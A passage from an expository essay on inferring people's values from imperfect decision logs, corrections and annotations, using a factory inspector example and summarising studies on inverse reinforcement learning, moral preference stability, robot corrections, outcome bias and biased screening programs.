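A more recent paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026), relaxes the assumption that people already know what they are doing. In it, an observer watches someone who is still learning. For instance, a new subscriber to a film service might try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best.

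How much an observer can learn about a person's values from her choices depends on how the person learns which option is best. Some learners are guaranteed only to improve until their average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer watching such a learner can do nearly as well as she does by assuming her latest choice is the best one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the other options. If she settles on thrillers and watches nothing else, her choices provide no more evidence about whether comedies are a close second.

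The other kind of learner becomes noisily rational over time. She keeps watching some comedies, and the better she likes them, the more she watches. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can estimate her values from these frequencies with increasing accuracy. In both cases the observer assumes that the learner eventually learns, which may not be true of an inspector who never finds out whether the batches she held were faulty.

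*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of people who may all be far from optimal. Its method requires a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps only the rewards consistent with every person's behaviour and limit.

Suppose two inspectors have the same L. One held a batch at 4%, and we assume that this cost at most 2,000 euros more than releasing it. Then 10,000 - 0.04 × L is at most 2,000, so L is at least 200,000 euros. The other released a batch at 3%, and we assume that this cost at most 5,000 euros more than holding it. Then 0.03 × L - 10,000 is at most 5,000, so L is at most 500,000 euros. Each further decision either narrows this range or leaves it unchanged.

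Kim and colleagues prove that with enough variety among the demonstrators, this method can approximate the set of rewards that would make the best behaviour optimal, even if no one behaves nearly that well. They also construct cases in which methods based on noisy rationality or on ranking the demonstrators keep making a substantial error. The guarantees for this method depend on the limits being correct. If L is really 400,000 euros, the release at 3% cost 2,000 euros more than holding. If we had allowed that inspector an error of only 1,000 euros, we would have concluded that L was at most about 367,000 euros, which excludes the true value. The limits come from outside the record, and setting one already requires a view about how good a person's decisions are.

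### Learning from people whose goals we know

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on examples in which the goal is known, so they don't have to write a model of human error. Each example pairs behaviour with the reward that the person or robot was supposed to pursue, and the network learns to predict the reward even from clumsy behaviour. They prove that with enough data this approaches the best possible estimate, as long as the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

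The factory could use the same idea on a small scale by giving the inspector practice batches and telling her to treat a fault as a loss of 200,000 euros. If her forecasts are accurate, she should start holding batches when the risk of a fault reaches 5%. If she starts at 2.5%, she is treating every risk as twice what it is. Her usual cutoff of about 3.3% would then imply that her own L is 150,000 euros, not 300,000. The factory could never separate her forecasts from her valuation using the earlier log, but it can with this exercise if she really adopts the assigned figure and makes the same errors on the practice batches as she does at work.

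## Inconsistent decisions, by one person and by many

The practice batches would mislead the factory if the inspector set her cutoff at 2.5% one week and 4% the next. A log can be inconsistent because one person's decisions vary from day to day, several people disagree, or views change over time.

Different kinds of inconsistency affect the estimate of L differently. If the inspector's cutoff varies randomly around 3.3%, the estimate of b falls because her choices respond less sharply to risk, but the estimate of L still converges to about 300,000 euros as the log grows. If two inspectors with different cutoffs share the log, the estimate of L also converges, but it may converge to a figure that neither would accept. If the inspector lowered her cutoff from 5% to 2% last year, her L rose from 200,000 to 500,000 euros. The estimate will be between those two figures, and the more old entries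 the analyst includes, the further it will be from her current L.

To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs names and dates in the log, and similar cases that come up repeatedly.

### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used invented cases in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, so they could repeat them exactly. They asked people which of two kidney patients should receive the only available organ. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped and their features reordered to make people less likely to notice. Many people missed sessions, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

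Three of the six pairs in each study were easy. More than 99% of answers to these favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, although their averages for individual pairs run from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

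In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47%, but on average each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin 20 times, that figure would have been about 59%. Most of the split therefore came from people disagreeing with each other rather than changing their own answers.

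Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For this pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they gave a different answer from usual and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. In the larger study, people also had to confirm each choice, and for the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features.

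Answers changed most when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices and used the gap between the two patients' scores to measure how difficult a pair was, rather than asking people directly. Across the controversial pairs in the larger study, the correlation between this gap and the stability of the answers was 0.43. Some of that correlation may result from the method, because the choices used to fit the weights included the repeated pairs, and inconsistent answers to a pair pull its fitted gap towards zero.

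This makes the weights harder to learn, because a single answer is least reliable in the close cases that an analyst most needs.

### One person, several models

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%.

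Some disagreement is unavoidable because 60 choices aren't enough to fit a model precisely. To measure how much, the researchers invented a decider who always followed a fixed checklist. Models fitted to that decider's sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. The researchers took the difference between this and the 80% agreement for real people as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions.

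Random slips could also explain the difference. A person with constant weights who sometimes slips would produce noisier data than the invented decider, so the models fitted to her sessions would agree less. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 choices, so they contained less fitting error than the models of single sessions. The gap between how much people agree with themselves and how much they agree with others is therefore probably larger than 80% and 73% suggest.

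The participants were members of the public, mostly in the United States, with nothing at stake. Doctors who make such decisions for a living might be more consistent.

### Choosing questions when the answers move

An analyst who can question the inspector could use each answer to choose the next question, asking about readings close to the inspector's estimated cutoff. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares this adaptive questioning with randomly chosen questions in simulations.

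The benefit of adaptive questioning, which selects the question expected to be most informative, depended on where the inconsistency came from. When simulated people had fixed weights but made random errors in comparing two options, it still learned their preferences faster than random questions did. When their weights varied slightly from question to question, it gave no advantage at almost any level of noise.

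Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who changed their weights partway through. With five features, the same method often recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse, because the old answers had steered it towards questions suited to the old weights. An analyst can give recent answers more influence, but she has to suspect a change first.

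### Why random slips average out

Suppose the inspector's own standards call for holding a certain kind of batch, but she mistakenly releases it at a rate e. If e is below one half, she holds more often than she releases, so a system that copies her most common action will get it right given enough decisions. The table gives the chance that the majority of her decisions is correct, assuming her mistakes are independent.

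| Slip rate | 1 decision | 11 decisions | 101 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Slips still make learning slower. With a slip rate of e, the share of right decisions exceeds the share of wrong ones by 1 - 2e, and the number of decisions needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 - 2e)². A slip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as much data as no slips, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as much.

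A log rarely contains 101 identical batches, but the logit model can combine evidence from batches with similar readings. It can't remove errors that are consistently in the same direction, such as those of an inspector who learned from a faulty manual. More data then only makes the wrong answer more certain, as in the bottom row of the table.

### Models that beat their experts

A system that learns the inspector's cutoff and applies it every time can make better decisions than she does. In the earlier logit example, with L at 300,000 euros, her slips cost an average of about 380 euros per batch at a 5% risk and 480 euros at 2%, by her own valuation. A system that matched how often she took each action would repeat those slips.

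Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgments. For most of them, the model matched the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

A short formula shows when this happens. Let R be the correlation between the psychologist's judgments and her model's, and V the correlation between the model's judgments and the truth. The model leaves out part of her judgment, and U is the correlation between that part and the truth. Her own accuracy is then

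R × V + √(1 - R²) × U.

If the model leaves out only random noise, U is zero and the inspector's accuracy is R × V, which is less than V. She does better than her model only if the part it leaves out contains enough real information. When R is 0.8, for example, U has to be more than a third of V. She could meet this condition if she checked the seals and the log didn't record them. Goldberg's models also left out some real information, because the psychologists had picked up patterns that a weighted sum can't represent, but most of the psychologists hadn't picked up enough to do better than their models.

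The models could have succeeded without learning the experts' priorities. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that weighted sums with random weights outperform human judges, as long as each consideration counts in the right direction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he discussed a case in which equal weights helped to decide which bullet the Denver police should use. If nearly any sensible weights beat the expert, the model's advantage may come from its consistency, and the expert's particular weights may add little.

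### Chess players of limited strength

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in models that generate chess moves. They trained three models on human games from the website Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next move from transcripts that contained moves and results but no ratings. The researchers then rated each model by playing it against the chess program Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

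The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best of the players it learned from if all of them contribute equally in every position, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Players blunder in different ways, so a particular blunder is seldom the most common move.

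Lowering the temperature of the model with the 1000 limit raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding a few serious errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players it learned from made less varied moves. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random errors. If 1500 players all lack the same understanding, a vote among them can't supply it. The researchers also stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

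Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested the condition with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because the researchers had drawn each expert's false beliefs independently, so on a typical question about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones. If those 80 had shared one false belief, it would have outnumbered the right answer four to one. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often do share misconceptions. The inspector can only hold or release a batch, so all wrong decisions about it are the same, and she has to be right more than half the time for a vote to work.

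Experts can also complement one another. Suppose one inspector is better at judging paint and another at judging glue. If each mostly handles the product she knows better, a system trained on both inspectors' decisions can outperform either of them. But if they share both products equally, a system that copies how often they take each action does only as well as their average.

### Two inspectors, one log

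People who want different things can't correct one another's errors in this way. Suppose two inspectors share the work equally, and the log doesn't record who made each decision. One holds every batch with a risk above 2%, the other holds every batch above 10%, and neither makes mistakes in applying their threshold. If a delay costs 10,000 euros, the strict inspector values a fault at 500,000 euros and the lenient one at 100,000.

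Together, the two inspectors release every batch below 2%, hold every batch above 10% and hold half of those in between. If the readings are spread evenly from 0% to 12%, a logit model fitted to this log puts the cutoff at 6%, which implies an L of about 167,000 euros. The model describes a single erratic inspector with a cutoff that neither real inspector uses. A longer log would make the estimate more precise but no closer to either inspector's cutoff.

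A system using this cutoff would release a batch at 4%, which by the strict inspector's valuation costs 10,000 euros more than holding it. It would hold a batch at 8%, which by the lenient inspector's valuation costs 2,000 euros more than releasing it.

An analyst might notice the mixture because the share of batches held stays at 50% as the risk rises from 2% to 10%, whereas one erratic inspector would hold more batches as the risk rose. This difference becomes harder to see as more people share the log. If 30 inspectors have cutoffs scattered around 6%, the share also rises smoothly. With the right scatter, it follows the same curve as the logit model of one person who makes random slips, and the analyst needs to know which inspector made each decision to tell the two cases apart.

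Taking the majority decision doesn't settle the disagreement either. If the lenient inspector handles 80% of the batches, a system that takes the most common action will adopt her cutoff of 10%, and the strict inspector's view will have no effect. If the staff rota changed, the system could switch to the strict cutoff even though neither inspector had changed their mind.

Whether the factory should average the two inspectors' cutoffs depends on why they differ. If the inspectors agree about how bad a fault is but misjudge the risk in opposite directions, a cutoff between theirs may be better than either. If they agree about the risk but not about how bad a fault is, the average is a compromise that nobody chose. If the log records which inspector made each decision, a system can learn each cutoff separately, and the factory can decide which one it wants.

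### Annotators and conflicting principles

Developers of AI chatbots pool judgments on a much larger scale. They ask people, called annotators, which of two replies is better, and train a model on the answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the freedom this gives annotators to decide what "better" means. Suppose a user who feels tired asks for health advice. One annotator may put accuracy first, another may want to send the user to a doctor, and a third may want to avoid causing alarm. They could disagree about which reply is better, and the record would contain only their choices.

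The researchers examined two public datasets about safe replies, one from the AI company Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two replies each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, the annotators still chose the other reply 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in the PKU data.

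Buyl and colleagues then used a version of the logit model to estimate how much priority the annotators gave each principle when principles conflicted. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism ranked near the top, while being helpful and being obedient ranked near the bottom. That order isn't surprising, because this part of the data was about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict, so none acted as a constraint.

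The ranking also depended on what the annotators had to judge. In the PKU data, they chose which reply was better overall, which was more helpful, and which was safer. The helpfulness judgments implied a different order from the overall judgments for 26% of pairs of principles, and the safety judgments did so for 32%.

Models didn't always learn the annotators' priorities. Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies annotators prefer, then use it to train a chatbot. In Anthropic's data, two reward models that the researchers trained ordered 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The two language models trained with them ordered 71% and 44% of pairs differently, slightly more than before that training.

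These results don't show how much individual annotators disagreed, because Buyl and colleagues treat everyone in a dataset as a single annotator. The priorities they estimate are pooled, as is the 6% cutoff. When annotators rejected the response that the principles agreed on, they may have made a mistake or cared about something missing from the list of 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misread what a principle required. Buyl and colleagues want future datasets to record how annotators decide when principles conflict, and why. If the datasets also identified each annotator, even by a code, researchers could tell whether one person was inconsistent or several people disagreed.

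## What corrections reveal and what they hide

The inspector's log already contains her supervisor's judgment too, because he sometimes overrules her. Each time he does, he marks a decision he thinks was wrong, and a system might learn from those corrections.

Developers usually turn a correction into data by assuming that the person who made it preferred the new option to the original. If the inspector releases a batch at p = 5% and the supervisor changes this to a hold, we would infer that his L is at least 200,000 euros, just as if he had made the decision himself. The inspector's L may be different.

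### What a correction adds to a choice

A correction records the rejected option, which many logs leave out. For example, if a dispatcher changes a planned route, the log has both versions. But the change shows only that he preferred the new route to the planned one. He may have stopped looking as soon as he found a route that was good enough.

Overruling someone also takes effort, so a correction suggests that the difference mattered. Suppose the supervisor counts the time and the argument as a cost k of 2,000 euros. He then overrules a release only if

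pL - C > k.

If he overrules a release at 5%, L must be more than 240,000 euros, while an ordinary hold implies only that L is more than 200,000. If he sees the release and leaves it alone, L is at most 240,000, compared with at most 200,000 if he had released the batch himself. A correction is therefore stronger evidence than a choice, and leaving a decision alone is weaker evidence. The log doesn't record k, so an analyst has to estimate it some other way.

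This reasoning assumes that the supervisor noticed the decision, knew better than the inspector and cared enough to act. The cost k accounts only for how much he cared. He may know less than she does. Suppose she holds a batch at 1% because its seal is scuffed, and he sees only the reading and releases it. A system that treated his decision as the better one would learn to release batches that she was right to hold.

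### When nobody objects

If the supervisor leaves a decision alone, he may agree with it or he may never have seen it. Suppose L is 300,000 euros and a new inspector wrongly releases 100 batches at 5%. The supervisor looks at 20 of them and overrules all 20. A system that treats every decision he left alone as approved would count 80 judgments in favour of releasing and 20 in favour of holding, and estimate L at below 200,000 euros. If the log recorded which batches he had looked at, the system could exclude the other 80 and count only the 20 judgments in favour of holding.

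*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a machine only when it needs correcting. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full payment.

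People in the study were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give the better robot corrections it didn't need. The researchers had instead expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the worse robot was heading for failure 48 times and the better one 16 times. Whatever the cause, how people responded to a mistake depended on the robot's record as well as on the mistake. If supervisors behave the same way, their silence is least reliable as evidence about the inspectors who make the most mistakes.

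### Pushing a robot

Much of the research on corrections comes from robotics, where a person can correct a machine by pushing it. Engineers traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so the robot gave way and then returned to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. If someone pushes down on an arm that is carrying a mug high above a table, the robot should infer that height matters and stay low for the rest of the task.

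Their robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and its height above the table. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates the whole path the person had in mind by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path - features of the planned path).

The number α sets how far a single push can move the weights. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of zero on height, its planned path has a total height of 10, and the bent path has a total of 6. With α at 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (6 - 10) = -0.4, so the robot now counts height against a path. It plans a new path with this weight and follows it.

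Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from a model in which people are noisily rational, with a penalty for physical effort. They tested it with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The three tasks were to get the robot to keep a cup upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way to pushes but then returned to its original path.

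With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it any easier to predict.

The experiment shows that a robot can recover a simple objective from a few pushes. However, the researchers had chosen the objective and shown participants the desired path, so everyone knew what to correct. The robot also started with the right list of features and had only two to consider in each task. *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), a later article by the same researchers, explains that a person often pushes a robot on purpose because it isn't doing the task correctly. A system that learns from an office log needs a similar assumption about the people who edit it.

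### Corrections the system can't explain

If a robot's model of human preferences includes only height and speed, the robot will misinterpret a push away from a sleeping cat. It may infer that the person wanted it to move higher or more slowly, because its model allows no other explanation. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem if every explanation the robot considers is wrong.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have a robot estimate how well any of its available objectives could explain what a person did. The robot uses this estimate to decide how to take the person's input into account. They applied the method to both corrections and full demonstrations of a task, using a seven-joint robot arm.

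The supervisor could cause a similar problem by overruling a release at 1% because he noticed a scuffed seal. A system given only the reading and the cost of delay would infer that L is at least 1,000,000 euros. If he also approves releases at 3%, which imply that L is at most about 333,000, no single value of L fits both judgments. The system could then give the odd correction less weight, which would protect its estimate of L, but it still wouldn't account for seals. It also needs other judgments for comparison before it can identify the correction as odd.

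A person may also fail to show a preference about something the robot knows about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who demonstrate how to carry a cup across a cluttered table. If the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. In the paper's model, each feature's effect on behaviour depends on its weight multiplied by the attention the person gives it, so if attention is zero, any weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

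With their method, the robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, then asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. They tested this kind of request with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, the new demonstrations improved the reward it learned, but only by about 2% of the range between the best and worst paths. When it asked for more demonstrations without saying why, or first showed people what it would currently do, the learned reward got slightly worse on average. The researchers had told participants in advance that all four features mattered and made sure the robot always named the right one. The result suggests that people respond better to a specific question, but the study didn't test whether the robot could tell indifference from inattention.

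### Learning from when people step in

The timing of a correction may also be informative. A person who lets a robot arm travel halfway before grabbing it probably found the first part acceptable. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned each of 876 corrections into two sets of comparisons. The corrections came from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

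In one set, the researchers compared the corrected path with the path the robot would have taken, at 30 matching points, and assumed that the corrected path was better at each. The other set covers the time before the person stepped in, and there they assumed that the situation got slightly worse from each moment to the next. They trained a small neural network on each set to score every moment, then tested whether they could tell from the scores where the person wanted the object to go and how soon the person would intervene.

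Comparisons with the corrected path identified the goal better, while comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when the person would intervene. In early tests averaged over several settings, timing predictions were off by about 0.94 seconds with scores from before the intervention and 1.18 seconds with scores from the corrected path. A model that combined both sets did well at both tasks but wasn't clearly better at either than the best single set. It did about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

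The system needed to know the true goals of the training examples, and the robot never acted on what it learned. The study shows that the timing of a correction is informative, but its data contained only attempts in which someone intervened, so it can't show how to interpret an attempt that nobody corrected. Assuming a steady decline before each correction may be wrong when the person was looking away and noticed the problem late.

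In a factory log, the time of a correction is also useful because it can show whether the supervisor already knew how the batch had turned out.

### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known when it was made. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and -0.05 when he died.

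Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count did not prevent the bias. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they ought to consider the outcome, and seven said no. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed the bias.

The physician might have known something that the students didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. One man turned down a certain 200 dollars for an 80% chance of 300. On a scale from -30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and -6.5 when he lost.

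Outcomes also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate had chosen which decks of cards to draw from for both of them. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. A supervisor with the same tendency would check an unlucky inspector's work more closely than a lucky one's, and so find more to correct in it.

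These were small experiments on students, but a much larger one found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Those who saw a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who saw a failure, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. Part of the increase may come from the design, because the original participants saw both outcomes and some remembered their earlier ratings. Even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

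### Twenty faulty batches

Suppose L is 300,000 euros and the inspector releases 1,000 batches, each with a 2% risk of being faulty. Releasing a batch has an expected cost of 6,000 euros, compared with 10,000 for holding it, so she is right to release every one. About 20 turn out to be faulty. The supervisor looks only at those 20 and records each time that she should have held the batch.

All 20 corrections are wrong given what she could have known. A system that learns from them alone would infer that the expected loss from a fault, 0.02 × L, is at least the 10,000 euros that a delay costs, so L is at least 500,000 euros. If it then held all 1,000 batches, the delays would cost 10 million euros to prevent faults that would have cost 6 million.

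If the same thing happens with batches that have a 1% chance of being faulty, the corrections imply that L is at least 1,000,000 euros. The implied loss is larger for safer batches. In a long log, a batch with a very low reading will eventually turn out to be faulty, and the correction will raise the estimate again. Allowing for random slips doesn't help, because when every correction favours holding, the logit model's fit keeps improving however large L gets.

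The system could instead count the other 980 batches as approved. At a risk of 2% this gives the right answer, because approvals greatly outnumber corrections. But a supervisor who reacts only to faults will correct 2% of releases at a risk of 2% and 5% at a risk of 5%, so his corrections reproduce the fault rate whatever he thinks a fault costs. If the inspector released batches at every level of risk, the supervisor would overrule half of them only when the risk reached 50%. A system that took this as his cutoff would put L at 20,000 euros. Depending on how it interprets his silence, a system could infer a loss of 20,000 euros or more than 500,000 from the same supervisor's corrections, and neither figure would reflect his values.

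His corrections also all go in one direction. Nobody learns whether a held batch was good, so he never overrules a needless hold.

He should still take faults into account. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are relevant when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when the outcomes help to estimate the risk of similar decisions in future. If 60 of the 1,000 batches had been faulty instead of 20, he would have good reason to suspect the gauge or the inspector's reading of it. He should then correct p, but the number of faults is no evidence of how bad each one is.

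### Choosing what to review

The factory could have the supervisor review a random sample of decisions, including holds, instead of only the releases that went wrong. Suppose he reviews 100 releases with a 2% risk of a fault and 100 with a 5% risk. Even if he still overrules every faulty batch, judging the rest by their risk would lead him to approve about 98 of the first group and none of the second. The system could then infer that his cutoff lies between 2% and 5%.

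At ten minutes each, reviewing 100 randomly chosen batches takes nearly 17 hours, while reviewing 20 faulty ones takes just over three. Random reviews can also miss rare mistakes. If one release in 1,000 is a serious error, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

The supervisor can use his time better by reviewing more of the difficult cases, as long as the log records how likely each case was to be reviewed. Suppose 900 releases are well below the cutoff and 100 are close to it. He reviews 90 of the easy cases, chosen at random, and all 100 of the close ones. He overrules 3 of the easy cases and 40 of the close ones. Each easy case he reviewed represents ten, so the estimated number of wrong releases is 30 + 40 = 70, or 7% of the total. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be 43 of 190, or 23%. One drawback of the adjustment is that a single unusual judgment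 about an easy case counts ten times.

He should still investigate faults, and he can mark those reviews in the log so that a system doesn't treat them as part of the random sample.

Hiding the outcome from the reviewer removes the source of the bias. This may require a second person, because the supervisor will often have heard about a faulty batch from the customer. A reviewer who never sees outcomes also can't notice that the gauge is failing. The factory could ask the reviewer to record one judgment before seeing the result and another after. The system would learn about L from the first judgment, and any change in the second would show how much the outcome affected the reviewer.

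A reviewer also needs to know what the inspector knew. The Colorado Division of Probation Services, in *Trust the process not the product* (2019), advises reviewers to consider the information available at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it. This is easier if the inspector writes down the reading, the state of the seal and the cost of delay when she decides. If she adds them after a fault, she may remember the evidence differently or want to defend herself. Writing everything down slows her work, and it isn't enough to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants had all the relevant information, and the result still influenced them.

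Finally, the supervisor could record his approvals as well as his corrections, so that the system could distinguish decisions he had accepted from ones he had never seen. But approving takes only a click, and he can click without looking. To find out how often he does, the factory could add invented cases in which the decision is clearly wrong. If he approves four out of ten, his other approvals are weak evidence that he agreed with the inspector. The invented cases also take up his time, and he may become more careful once he knows about them.

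## What a system learns when the record is systematically wrong

The factory can test its supervisor with invented mistakes only if somebody there knows they are mistakes. Suppose everyone shares a false belief. A new hardener makes 6% of batches crack after two years, but the gauge shows a risk of 2%, and the factory follows up each batch for only one year. With L at 300,000 euros, releasing such a batch has an expected cost of 18,000 euros, which is 8,000 more than the cost of holding it. The inspector trusts the gauge, so she releases 88% of batches with a reading of 2%, as in the earlier logit example, and her supervisor sees nothing wrong.

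Unlike her random slips, this error is always in the same direction. A system trained on the log might copy the error and release 88% of these batches, or amplify it and release them all. If its earlier training included the fact that the hardener cracks, it might correct the error. It might also learn something broader, such as playing down risks unrelated to hardener.

### A program built to agree with a panel

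In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school was rejecting three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Franglen wanted to reduce his colleagues' workload and make their decisions more consistent, so he studied how they chose and wrote rules that imitated them.

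Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the result in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, IEEE Spectrum reports, and women lost three points on average.

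The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination, investigated and published its findings in February 1988. It found that the school might have refused interviews to up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. Four days after publication, a minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

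Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias already in the system rather than adding a new one. The school judged the program by how closely it matched the panel, so it would have rated the program lower if Franglen had left out the penalties.

Some staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces during an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He offered the first point as a defence, but the bias came from the past admissions data.

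He had written the rules by hand, which made them easier to investigate. Anyone who read the program could find the penalty for a foreign name, whereas a panel member with the same prejudice could have denied it. A system that learns its rules from examples may not contain any line where the penalty appears.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes such a system, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team trained models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

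Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but the models could still use other differences between men's and women's CVs. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

The Amazon case is weaker evidence of copying than St George's. Dastin doesn't say what counted as a good candidate in the training data, so the models may have either copied recruiters' biased decisions or learned what was typical of past applicants. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

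### A student that outperforms its supervisor

A system that has knowledge from sources other than its teacher may not copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having weak AI models supervise stronger ones, to learn whether people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

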